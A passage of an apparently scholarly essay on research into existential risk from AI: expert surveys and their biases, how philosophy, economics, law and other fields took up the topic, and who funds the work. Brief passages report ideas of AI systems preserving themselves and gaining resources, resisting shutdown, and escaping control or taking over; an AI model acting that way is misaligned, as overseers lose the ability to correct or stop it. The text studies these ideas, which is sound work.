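Wording had a far greater effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but when the question asked about every *occupation* instead, the date moved to 2116. On the task question, researchers put the even chance 17 years away when they chose a date for a given probability, and 34 years away when they chose a probability for a given date.

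Critics have used such results to argue against surveys of this kind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might lean towards alarm, and O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged access to the future. In the survey's defence, the median estimates for extinction stayed between 5 and 10 per cent however Grace's team phrased the question, but every version asked for a bare percentage. Her paper cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave much lower answers. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them might be smaller, but a median of 5 per cent could still mean little more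 than that they consider extinction unlikely but possible.

### Who chooses to answer

The response rates were 15 and 4 per cent, so either result may partly reflect who took part. This effect can be large. When Kestin and Soares surveyed a Harvard audience before a talk, the median answer to a question adapted from Grace's was between 40 and 60 per cent.

An invitation can also attract people with particular views. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reproduce the letter they sent to the hundred most cited people in AI before *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The letter named the forthcoming book, including its subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies", and urged people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile. Grace's invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. Ninety-five per cent of those who answered at least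 one of her questions finished the survey, so few can have quit because it asked about extinction.

She also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part because of a passion for the subject. Their median was also 5 per cent, which is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the headline figure. Still, people who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher figures. The medians can match despite this because so many people answered "5"; the 45th percentile was also 5 per cent.

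Selection bias may also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may well have chosen other careers.

### Does ignorance breed calm?

Field's survey tested how well experts knew the arguments they were accepting or rejecting. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. One of the terms the survey covered was "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gain resources.

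The paper's abstract states that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results that figure is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little. Many respondents seem to have come across the idea without knowing its name, since 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

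People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research, in which case teaching the basic concepts would make more experts worry. But the cause could run the other way, since people who already fear superintelligence read about it and learn the vocabulary, while sceptics have little reason to.

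The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. About a tenth of the participants were safety researchers, most of whom Field had found through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The safety researchers strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, while academics and people in industry were close to neutral on average. Because the correlation is so weak, this small group could produce much of it even if knowing the term made no difference to the other participants' opinions.

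Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an author of a leading AI textbook, and another was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. No passage had a clear effect, although Russell's should have raised concern if ignorance were the main reason for low concern. But the test was weak, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, about 22 per passage, stayed for the questions that followed. A lecture course might have a larger effect than a short reading. For now, self-selection explains the results at least as well as ignorance does.

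### Opinion since 2023

Researchers changed their minds about the speed of AI much more than about its danger, at least at first. In 2016 and 2022, their combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. In the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release, that date was 13 years earlier, but the median probabilities of extinction were unchanged. On a related question about the long-run effects of such machines, the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Grace's team had expanded the 2023 survey from two conferences to six venues, but respondents from the original two gave similar answers to the rest.

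These results and O'Donovan's are now dated. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that O'Donovan's London team ran its survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Grace's project surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024, and the headline of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

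Later surveys have used different questions and respondents, which makes trends hard to establish. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters. In an earlier round, the median expert expected AI by 2040 to matter about as much as a "technology of the century", a large effect but well short of existential catastrophe. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026, before that year's best-known warnings.

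AI researchers may have since become more cautious. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) describes a survey published that November in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace's respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent said faster progress would. The difference is large enough to suggest a real change, but Grace asked about AI progress in general, and a researcher can want faster progress in medical imaging and a halt to work on superintelligence. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but this is weaker evidence of opinion because the list of signatures doesn't show how many people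 read the statement and declined to sign.

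## How separate academic fields have taken up the subject

Since 2022, some philosophers, economists and lawyers have applied their methods to existential risk from AI. Their fields deal with questions that computer scientists have no special training to answer, such as what chance of extinction would be worth accepting, or who should pay if an AI system kills thousands of people. Other fields have hardly begun to study the subject, or have studied the people who give the warnings instead.

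### Computer science

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) once discouraged talk of superintelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes an AAAI panel that complained in 2012 of a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research". Researchers who worried about those outcomes could still publish work on smaller problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, discusses how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase in its way, a problem researchers could study without mentioning extinction.

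The association has since changed its view. It devoted a volume of the proceedings of its January conference in Singapore to a special track on AI alignment (AAAI, 2026). The talks scheduled for the track included one on how to report harm from general-purpose AI and another on how regulators could detect "compute structuring", in which a developer splits up its computing work to escape notice (AAAI, 2025).

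AI safety has become an ordinary part of computer science. By 2025 it accounted for more than 6 per cent of the papers at the main conferences, and people outside the groups that first worried about superintelligence wrote most of them. Few of these papers are about deception or loss of control, so the field has worked much more on making models behave as intended than on existential risk.

### Philosophy

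Philosophers had been writing about the subject for longer. Derek Parfit asked in 1984 how bad extinction would be, and in 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a special issue on the singularity, the idea that self-improving machines will far surpass human intelligence. However, most of the work before 2022 came from a few institutes such as Bostrom's.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) helped to interest professional philosophers in the subject. In June 2023, three weeks after publishing its statement on extinction, it advertised a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, one of the field's main general journals. CAIS was also running a fellowship for philosophers at the time. CAIS's director, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, edited the issue with the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. The issue, written by professional philosophers, came out in 2025. The Dutch national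 library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 articles in it, nearly all about AI safety. At least six of the 22 first authors also appear on the fellowship's news page.

The articles take different positions. Elliott Thornley uses decision theory to show how hard it is to design a useful agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to get switched off. Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligence with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken societies until one more shock makes them collapse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that "AI safety" should cover every effort to prevent harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms, and that researchers should judge each effort on its merits.

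Thorstad's own article is first on the library's list. In it, he disputes the self-improvement step in I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that it could then quickly exceed that level by several orders of magnitude, because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars companies spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. A well-known 1960 model of population growth implied that the number of people on Earth would become infinite by 2026.

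The usual answer is that AI systems that do research can be copied, unlike human researchers. If a company can run a million copies, research effort might grow faster than good ideas become scarce. The history of drug development can't show which effect would be stronger, because it relied on human chemists, who can't be copied.

Thorstad has also examined the arithmetic used to argue for reducing existential risk. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) considers a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of saving lives by preventing biological catastrophes. They imagined a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk by 1% of its present level, and assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for the next million years. On one of their three estimates of the risk, the programme buys a year of human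 life for between $18 and $50, compared with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best health charities.

The estimate leaves out all other causes of extinction, and Thorstad had already argued in 2022 that a high risk leaves less of a future to save. If the total risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, as some people who work on the subject believe, the cost of saving a year of life rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, but at 1 per cent a century it stays at $18 to $50. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on an effective altruism forum, calls Thorstad's papers well worth reading but maintains that the argument fails.

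Philosophers have kept writing about the subject since the special issue. *July Edition* (Pattison, 2025), a newsletter on the philosophy of computing, announced that *Philosophical Studies* wanted papers for another issue, on superintelligent robots. It also describes an article in the same journal by Jakob Stenseke, who worries that public discussion of how to control a superintelligence might help it escape control or lead it to see people as a threat.

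There is now also a specialist journal, *Philosophy of AI*, whose first volume opens with a paper by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (Löhr, *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*). According to a commentary in the journal, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the three reverse the usual order of argument by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could save us. They find four possibilities: AI never becomes that powerful, people ban the research, the systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to put most of their confidence in some combination of these.

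### Economics

Economists have long put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and a few had applied the method to catastrophes before 2022. Martin and Pindyck's paper on averting several catastrophes at once appeared in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal. The best-known work on AI since 2022 is by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how long a society should keep using a technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone.

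In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption per person by a fraction *g* and carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. Let *v*(*c*) be the value of a year of life to someone whose yearly consumption is *c*, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. One more year of AI brings an expected loss of *δ* × *v*(*c*) and a gain of *g*. Society should therefore continue until the two are equal:

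*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

If AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the ratio of growth to risk, *g*/*δ*, is 10. People should then use AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people as they get richer.

If doubling consumption adds the same amount to well-being however rich someone already is, *v*(*c*) rises very slowly, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before society should stop. That takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra wealth loses its value faster (a "risk aversion" of 2, in economists' terms), *v*(*c*) reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57 per cent. Society should then stop after four and a half years, after running a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead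 of 1, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and society should not start at all under either assumption.

Jones calls his two values for the yearly risk "completely made up", but the model is useful for showing what the answer depends on. In a second version, with a single gamble at the start, he finds that even infinite wealth would not justify a risk above 7 per cent at a risk aversion of 2, because wealth can do only so much good for anyone. Longer lives change the result much more. If AI also halved the death rate, people who expected growth of 10 per cent should accept a risk of up to 29 per cent, since they would be exchanging one chance of dying for another.

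In Jones's model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Parfit would have objected strongly, and Jones himself notes that many people feel the two are different.

*American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones then turned to how much people should spend on safety if AI arrives anyway, a question he at first thought too open-ended for standard economics. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than yearly output per head. How much to spend depends on whether the money would reduce the risk, which nobody knows, so Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions about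 the effect of spending and the size of the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8 per cent of national output. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, where the risk was small or money could do little about it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe would justify large investments in safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which a society that stops developing technology is perfectly safe. They argue that if dangerous technology already exists, further progress may help protect against it and make people rich enough to pay for safety, so the growth rate that minimises risk may be high.

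Economists themselves are writing this literature, and leading outlets have published some of it. But it is small, and its authors are close to the older community. Jones thanks Toby Ord and Philip Trammell for their comments, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work began as a paper for an Oxford institute that effective altruists helped build.

### Law and political science

A few legal scholars had also written about catastrophes in general. The federal judge Richard Posner published *Catastrophe* in 2004, and Jonathan Wiener later wrote about the "tragedy of the uncommons". American law reviews have since begun to publish work on superintelligence. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even if the person they work for orders it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*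 (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the systems would have something to lose from a conflict with people.

Lawyers write most of this literature, though O'Keefe works for LawAI, which exists to study such questions, and Goldstein was one of the philosophers on the CAIS page. The subject suits lawyers because they can break it into familiar problems such as liability, insurance and agency, and a court can decide who pays for an accident without settling the probability of extinction.

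Political scientists have done less on the subject than their extensive writing about nuclear deterrence might suggest. Nathan Sears argued for more attention to it before ChatGPT existed, in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), published in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), one of the most widely discussed recent papers on superintelligence and international security, came from outside the field. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded an AI company. They argue that states will deter one another from attempting to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt, much as nuclear powers deter attacks.

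The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita has since modeled the race between companies with Dziuda and Polborn. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. A faster firm is more likely to reach general AI first but also more likely to cause a disaster. If the same resources are spread over more firms, each puts more into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects winning to leave it worse off, presumably because it would be no safer if a rival got there first. The paper was circulated through the National Bureau of Economic Research, whose working papers reach economists first. Political science has good tools for studying the subject, but political scientists have so far used them less than one would expect.

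### Sociology, science studies and history

Sociologists wrote about man-made catastrophe long before anyone called it existential risk. Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society* (1986) that modern societies increasingly have to manage dangers they create, and Lee Clarke urged people in *Worst Cases* (2006) to think about what is possible as well as what is probable.

Since 2022, researchers in these fields have mostly studied the people who give the warnings. Silva and Oduro draw on work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2023), who describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that grew up largely outside universities and has its own vocabulary, methods, trusted sources and funders. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, examines longtermism as an ideology of technology leaders. Longtermism is the view that people should give great moral weight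 to the very distant future, and Kessler argues that it gives these leaders a different sense of historical time from the one in the older belief in progress.

Such research can explain why an idea appealed to certain people and where their money came from, but it can't show whether the idea is true. A sociologist could study the atomic scientists of 1945 in the same way, as a close group of men with shared assumptions and unusual access to politicians, without learning whether a hydrogen bomb would work. Researchers have done less to study the people who dismiss the danger, who also have their own communities and funders.

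Historians have written least about AI itself. The main histories of the idea of extinction are *X-Risk* (2020) by Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has worked with the existential risk institutes, and *Human Extinction* (2023) by Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement and now attacks it. Apolline Taillandier's study of transhumanist stories about the future appeared in *History and Theory*, a respected historical journal, in 2021. Other fields also draw on history. Jehn and colleagues found that authors who write about pandemics and the foundations of the field often look to the past for lessons. Luke Kemp, who comes from the Cambridge centre rather than a history department, did this on a large scale in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), about the collapse of past societies.

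### Has AI crowded out other dangers?

Research on AI had not visibly displaced research on other dangers by 2023, when Jehn and colleagues' count ends. General, mostly philosophical papers and work on governance dominated the field until 2010. Research then spread to more specific subjects, including, from 2015, how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

Climate scientists were already debating how much attention to give worst-case outcomes when ChatGPT appeared. In August 2022, Kemp and ten co-authors argued in *Climate Endgame*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of warming, including human extinction. They asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for a special report. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that climate research already relied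 too heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios.

The IPCC chose cities as the subject of its only special report in the current cycle, but research on extremes continued. Timothy Lenton, another author of *Climate Endgame*, led the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, on changes that may become irreversible, such as the death of coral reefs. Climate scientists seldom call any of this existential risk. They disagree about which scenarios are plausible, and AI has little to do with that disagreement.

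Biologists have also warned about research in their own field. In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, asking their colleagues not to create "mirror" bacteria. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Nobody can build such an organism yet, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. Kate Adamala, the first author, had herself worked towards making mirror cells, which made her more persuasive than a philosopher would have been. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what limits to set.

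AI helped bring biology into computer science. Silva and Oduro note that the safety policies of leading AI companies mostly cover three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. An engineer who tests whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological virus is working on two existential risks, AI and engineered pandemics.

Research on nuclear war has long been separate from the existential risk literature, with its own journals, experts and government funding. Two large studies have recently revived interest in the effects of nuclear war. In 2025 the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, their first major report on the subject in four decades. They found that it is still very uncertain how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and therefore how far the world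 would cool. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The panel is due to report in 2027.

AI prompted neither study. Congress ordered the first nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, and the second followed years of worsening relations between nuclear powers. On this evidence, AI has not drawn research away from the other dangers, but it has not done much to encourage it either, except in biology. Displacement would be hard to detect, however, because these publications would not show that a doctoral student who would once have studied nuclear winter had chosen AI instead.

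### Why some scholars stay away

Scholars who accept that a catastrophe is possible may still dislike the field that studies it. Cremer and Kemp gave the fullest criticism from inside the field, while working at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. They object to its definitions and to what they call its "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to become something better than human. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best world has the most total well-being, so that adding happy people is as good as making people happy. Strong longtermism is the view that many of our choices matter most for their effect on the distant future. Someone who accepts all three has reason to want a galaxy full of happy digital minds, whose number Bostrom has put as high as 10^58.

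Few people hold these views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and another in which 90 per cent of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men. They accept that an unpopular belief may be correct, but argue that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group should not rely on one contested set of values to decide which risks everyone should face, or which emergency powers would be justified to prevent them.

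The case for preventing extinction does not depend on the values that critics object to, and this is the best reply to their criticism. Jones reaches his conclusions using the same value of life that officials use for road safety, and he gives no weight to future people. The field has also changed, partly because of its critics. Kemp co-wrote both *Climate Endgame* and the 2025 review that found a wider range of subjects. The criticism of the field's membership remains more valid, since most authors are still men and most work in the United States or Britain.

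Timnit Gebru and Torres make a more hostile case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as one family of ideas. According to Silva and Oduro, they trace this family to early twentieth-century eugenics through a shared belief in measurable intelligence and a shared hope of producing superior beings. They argue that the promise of utopia and the threat of apocalypse belong together, because someone who believes that superintelligence will bring one or the other has a strong reason to build it before anyone less careful does. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build systems for specific tasks, which they can test properly.

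Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, brings a similar argument into philosophy. The Royal Institute of Philosophy's journal, *Philosophy*, published an earlier lecture of hers on the theme. She points out that Bostrom was on an Extropian email list as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and says that later books on longtermism leave this history out. In her view, longtermism lets AI companies present their business as philanthropy and excuse the harm they do now. She also doubts that language models can become agents, because she thinks agency requires the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. This last argument looks weak, since models were already carrying out long tasks by themselves when she spoke in April 2026, and a system might not need agency in her demanding sense to cause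 a disaster.

Much of the history is accurate. Jehn and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, also report that many of its early researchers had direct connections to transhumanism. But an argument's origins do not show that it is wrong. The soundness of Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines does not depend on what its later admirers believed about intelligence tests. The label also covers people who disagree about the main practical question, since Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence and others in the "bundle" are racing to build it. Gebru and Torres are closer to Yudkowsky on that question than to the companies.

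Silva and Oduro's stronger point is about whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". They report that most leading AI companies' safety policies set no threshold for racial discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as partial exceptions. Of 254 conference papers about race, only three described racial harm as a matter of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would in principle remove the boundary between safety and ethics, but it would not change who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that safety and ethics researchers are also unusually far apart in the wider network of co-authors. Nobody has asked scholars outside the field whether these criticisms keep them out, and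 many may simply have other things to study.

The table ranks the fields by how far their members now treat existential risk, or AI safety more broadly, as a normal subject for their leading journals and conferences. The order is a judgement, based on fewer publications for the lower half of the table.

| Field | Before 2022 | Since 2022 | In leading outlets? | Mostly written by | Depth of uptake |
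|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Small technical problems | Over 6% of main conference papers; AAAI alignment track | Yes | Members | Deep on safety, slight on extinction |
| Philosophy | Parfit, Bostrom, one special issue | *Philosophical Studies* issue, a new journal, Thorstad's criticisms | Yes | Members, some with support from CAIS | Deep |
| Economics | A few papers on catastrophes | Jones's models and the replies to them | Yes, but few papers | Members | Moderate |
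| Law | Posner, Wiener | Liability, law-following AI, AI rights | Some law reviews | Members, some at specialist institutes | Moderate |
| Sociology and science studies | Beck, Clarke | Studies of the safety community and longtermism | Mostly journals on communication and technology | Members and critics from AI ethics | Moderate, but about the people who warn |
| Political science | Nuclear deterrence, Sears | Models of races and deterrence | Little sign so far | Visitors and a few members | Slight |
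| History | Moynihan, Taillandier | Torres, Kemp | Rarely | Mostly visitors | Slight |

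## Money, posts and institutions

How long academic interest in existential risk lasts will depend partly on who pays for the work and on what terms. An economist who writes about it because it is in the news can change subject the following year. Permanent professorships and degree courses are harder to end, and a government institute still has staff and a budget after news coverage fades. By 2026 there was far more money than ever before, but more than half of it came through a single organisation, and many of the university posts were temporary.

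### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that global spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. It calculates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy alone gave about $46 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn funds, gave about $30 million.

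Funding has grown much faster since then. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training and recruiting people. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 it committed as much as in all of 2025. Part of the increase between 2023 and 2024 may come from a broader definition of AI safety.

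Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a site that raises money for such projects, compares the main donors. Adding up its figures gives the following totals, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Nine smaller funders | 62 | 338 |
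| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share (%) | 72 | 54 |

These figures are often best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one fund gives to another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund counts everything in two of Coefficient's public funds. The trend is still clear. Coefficient more than doubled its giving, but its share fell because other donors' giving grew even faster.

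Coefficient's share also differs somewhat from Moskovitz's. He put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, which the table counts under that fund. Coefficient also distributes money from donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that this funding more than doubled in 2025.

People who study other dangers have gained much less. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million went to AI and 7 per cent to biological risk. Coefficient has increased its biosecurity grants fivefold since 2024, to more than $150 million by September 2026, but that is less than a sixth of what it expected to spend on AI. Research on nuclear winter and supervolcanoes shows no sign of a similar boom.

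### The collapse of FTX

The field has already lost one large donor, the Future Fund, without warning. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, set up the charity in February 2022. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it gave AI safety projects $32 million by August. At that pace it would have given more in a year than Open Philanthropy did in 2023. The fund gave Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, $1.5 million for research on alignment theory, and Katja Grace's project $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers.

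FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT came out, and the FTX Future Fund shut down. Many recipients of grants made in the previous three months had to return the money.

The field recovered from FTX's collapse and then grew enormously, but Coefficient, an even larger donor, was still funding it. That recovery is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if Coefficient left.

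### If the largest donor left

Excluding Coefficient, the funders in Manifund's list gave $157 million in 2025, or 28 per cent of the total. In 2026 they would give about $850 million, which is more than all the funders, including Coefficient, gave in 2025.

The second figure is uncertain, however. By 1 November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its safety grants, and Longview had taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Excluding both amounts reduces the remainder to about $400 million. Losing Coefficient would then be a severe cut, leaving the field roughly 30 per cent below its 2025 total but still with several times what donors gave in 2023.

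A cut in Coefficient Giving's funding would hurt some organisations far more than others. Resolution, a new alignment group, began in 2026 with $160 million from Coefficient and, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, no other funder. FAR.AI, a research organisation, would be safer. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters.

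Long grants would reduce the harm, but only if the donor kept its promises. Coefficient has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that sum, so the rest presumably depends on later payments.

A donor can also lose interest in particular subjects while staying in the field. *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the foundation would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants. The change is small for the foundation but could close a group that works on one of those subjects. Coefficient Giving recognised this danger in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), where it admitted that it and Good Ventures supplied a "concentrated share" of the money and that other donors could correct its blind spots. Many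 of its main grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source.

Smaller donors have been unreliable even during the boom. Manifund reports that the Future of Life Institute has paused its fellowships for doctoral students, and that the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after nine years, although a successor replaced it. Another foundation announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived.

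The next large fortunes will probably come from AI. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away a tenth each year, all causes together would receive nearly $40 billion. The field would then depend less on Moskovitz and more on the price of AI shares. A crash could cut its income just as the public was losing interest in AI. A fall in cryptocurrency prices similarly preceded the end of the Future Fund. Researchers would also be studying companies from which their donors profit. The Astralis Foundation, which hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026, refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

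For now, AI safety funders are short of people to assess proposals. In the post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient grantmaker warns that hiring one fewer of them usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

### Why Oxford's institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, although it had not run out of money. Less than a year earlier, heads of AI companies had signed a statement about extinction. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happened, from the point of view of a researcher who worked there.

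Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute began as a three-year project. At first it had only three paid researchers besides him, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and the institute grew to about 40 staff. But in 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring. It could not replace researchers who left, and much of the grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of those who remained.

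Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". It once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. But he also admits that the institute neglected university politics, offended colleagues by misjudging how they would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. The faculty might well describe the same events differently. In its statement, reproduced in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* (2024), the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and gave no reason.

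The institute's short contracts also made it easy to close. It hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of them. Sandberg defends this as a way to take a chance on unusual candidates, because Oxford found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. But it meant the faculty could empty the institute by letting contracts run out, which it could not have done with permanent professors.

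The Future of Humanity Institute's work continued elsewhere after it closed. Its largest team, which studied how to govern AI, had already left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and became an independent organisation. In its closing statement, the institute said that its topics had moved from "the margins of a single philosophy department" to AI companies, government agencies, non-profit organisations and specialised academic centres.

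### Who pays for a university post

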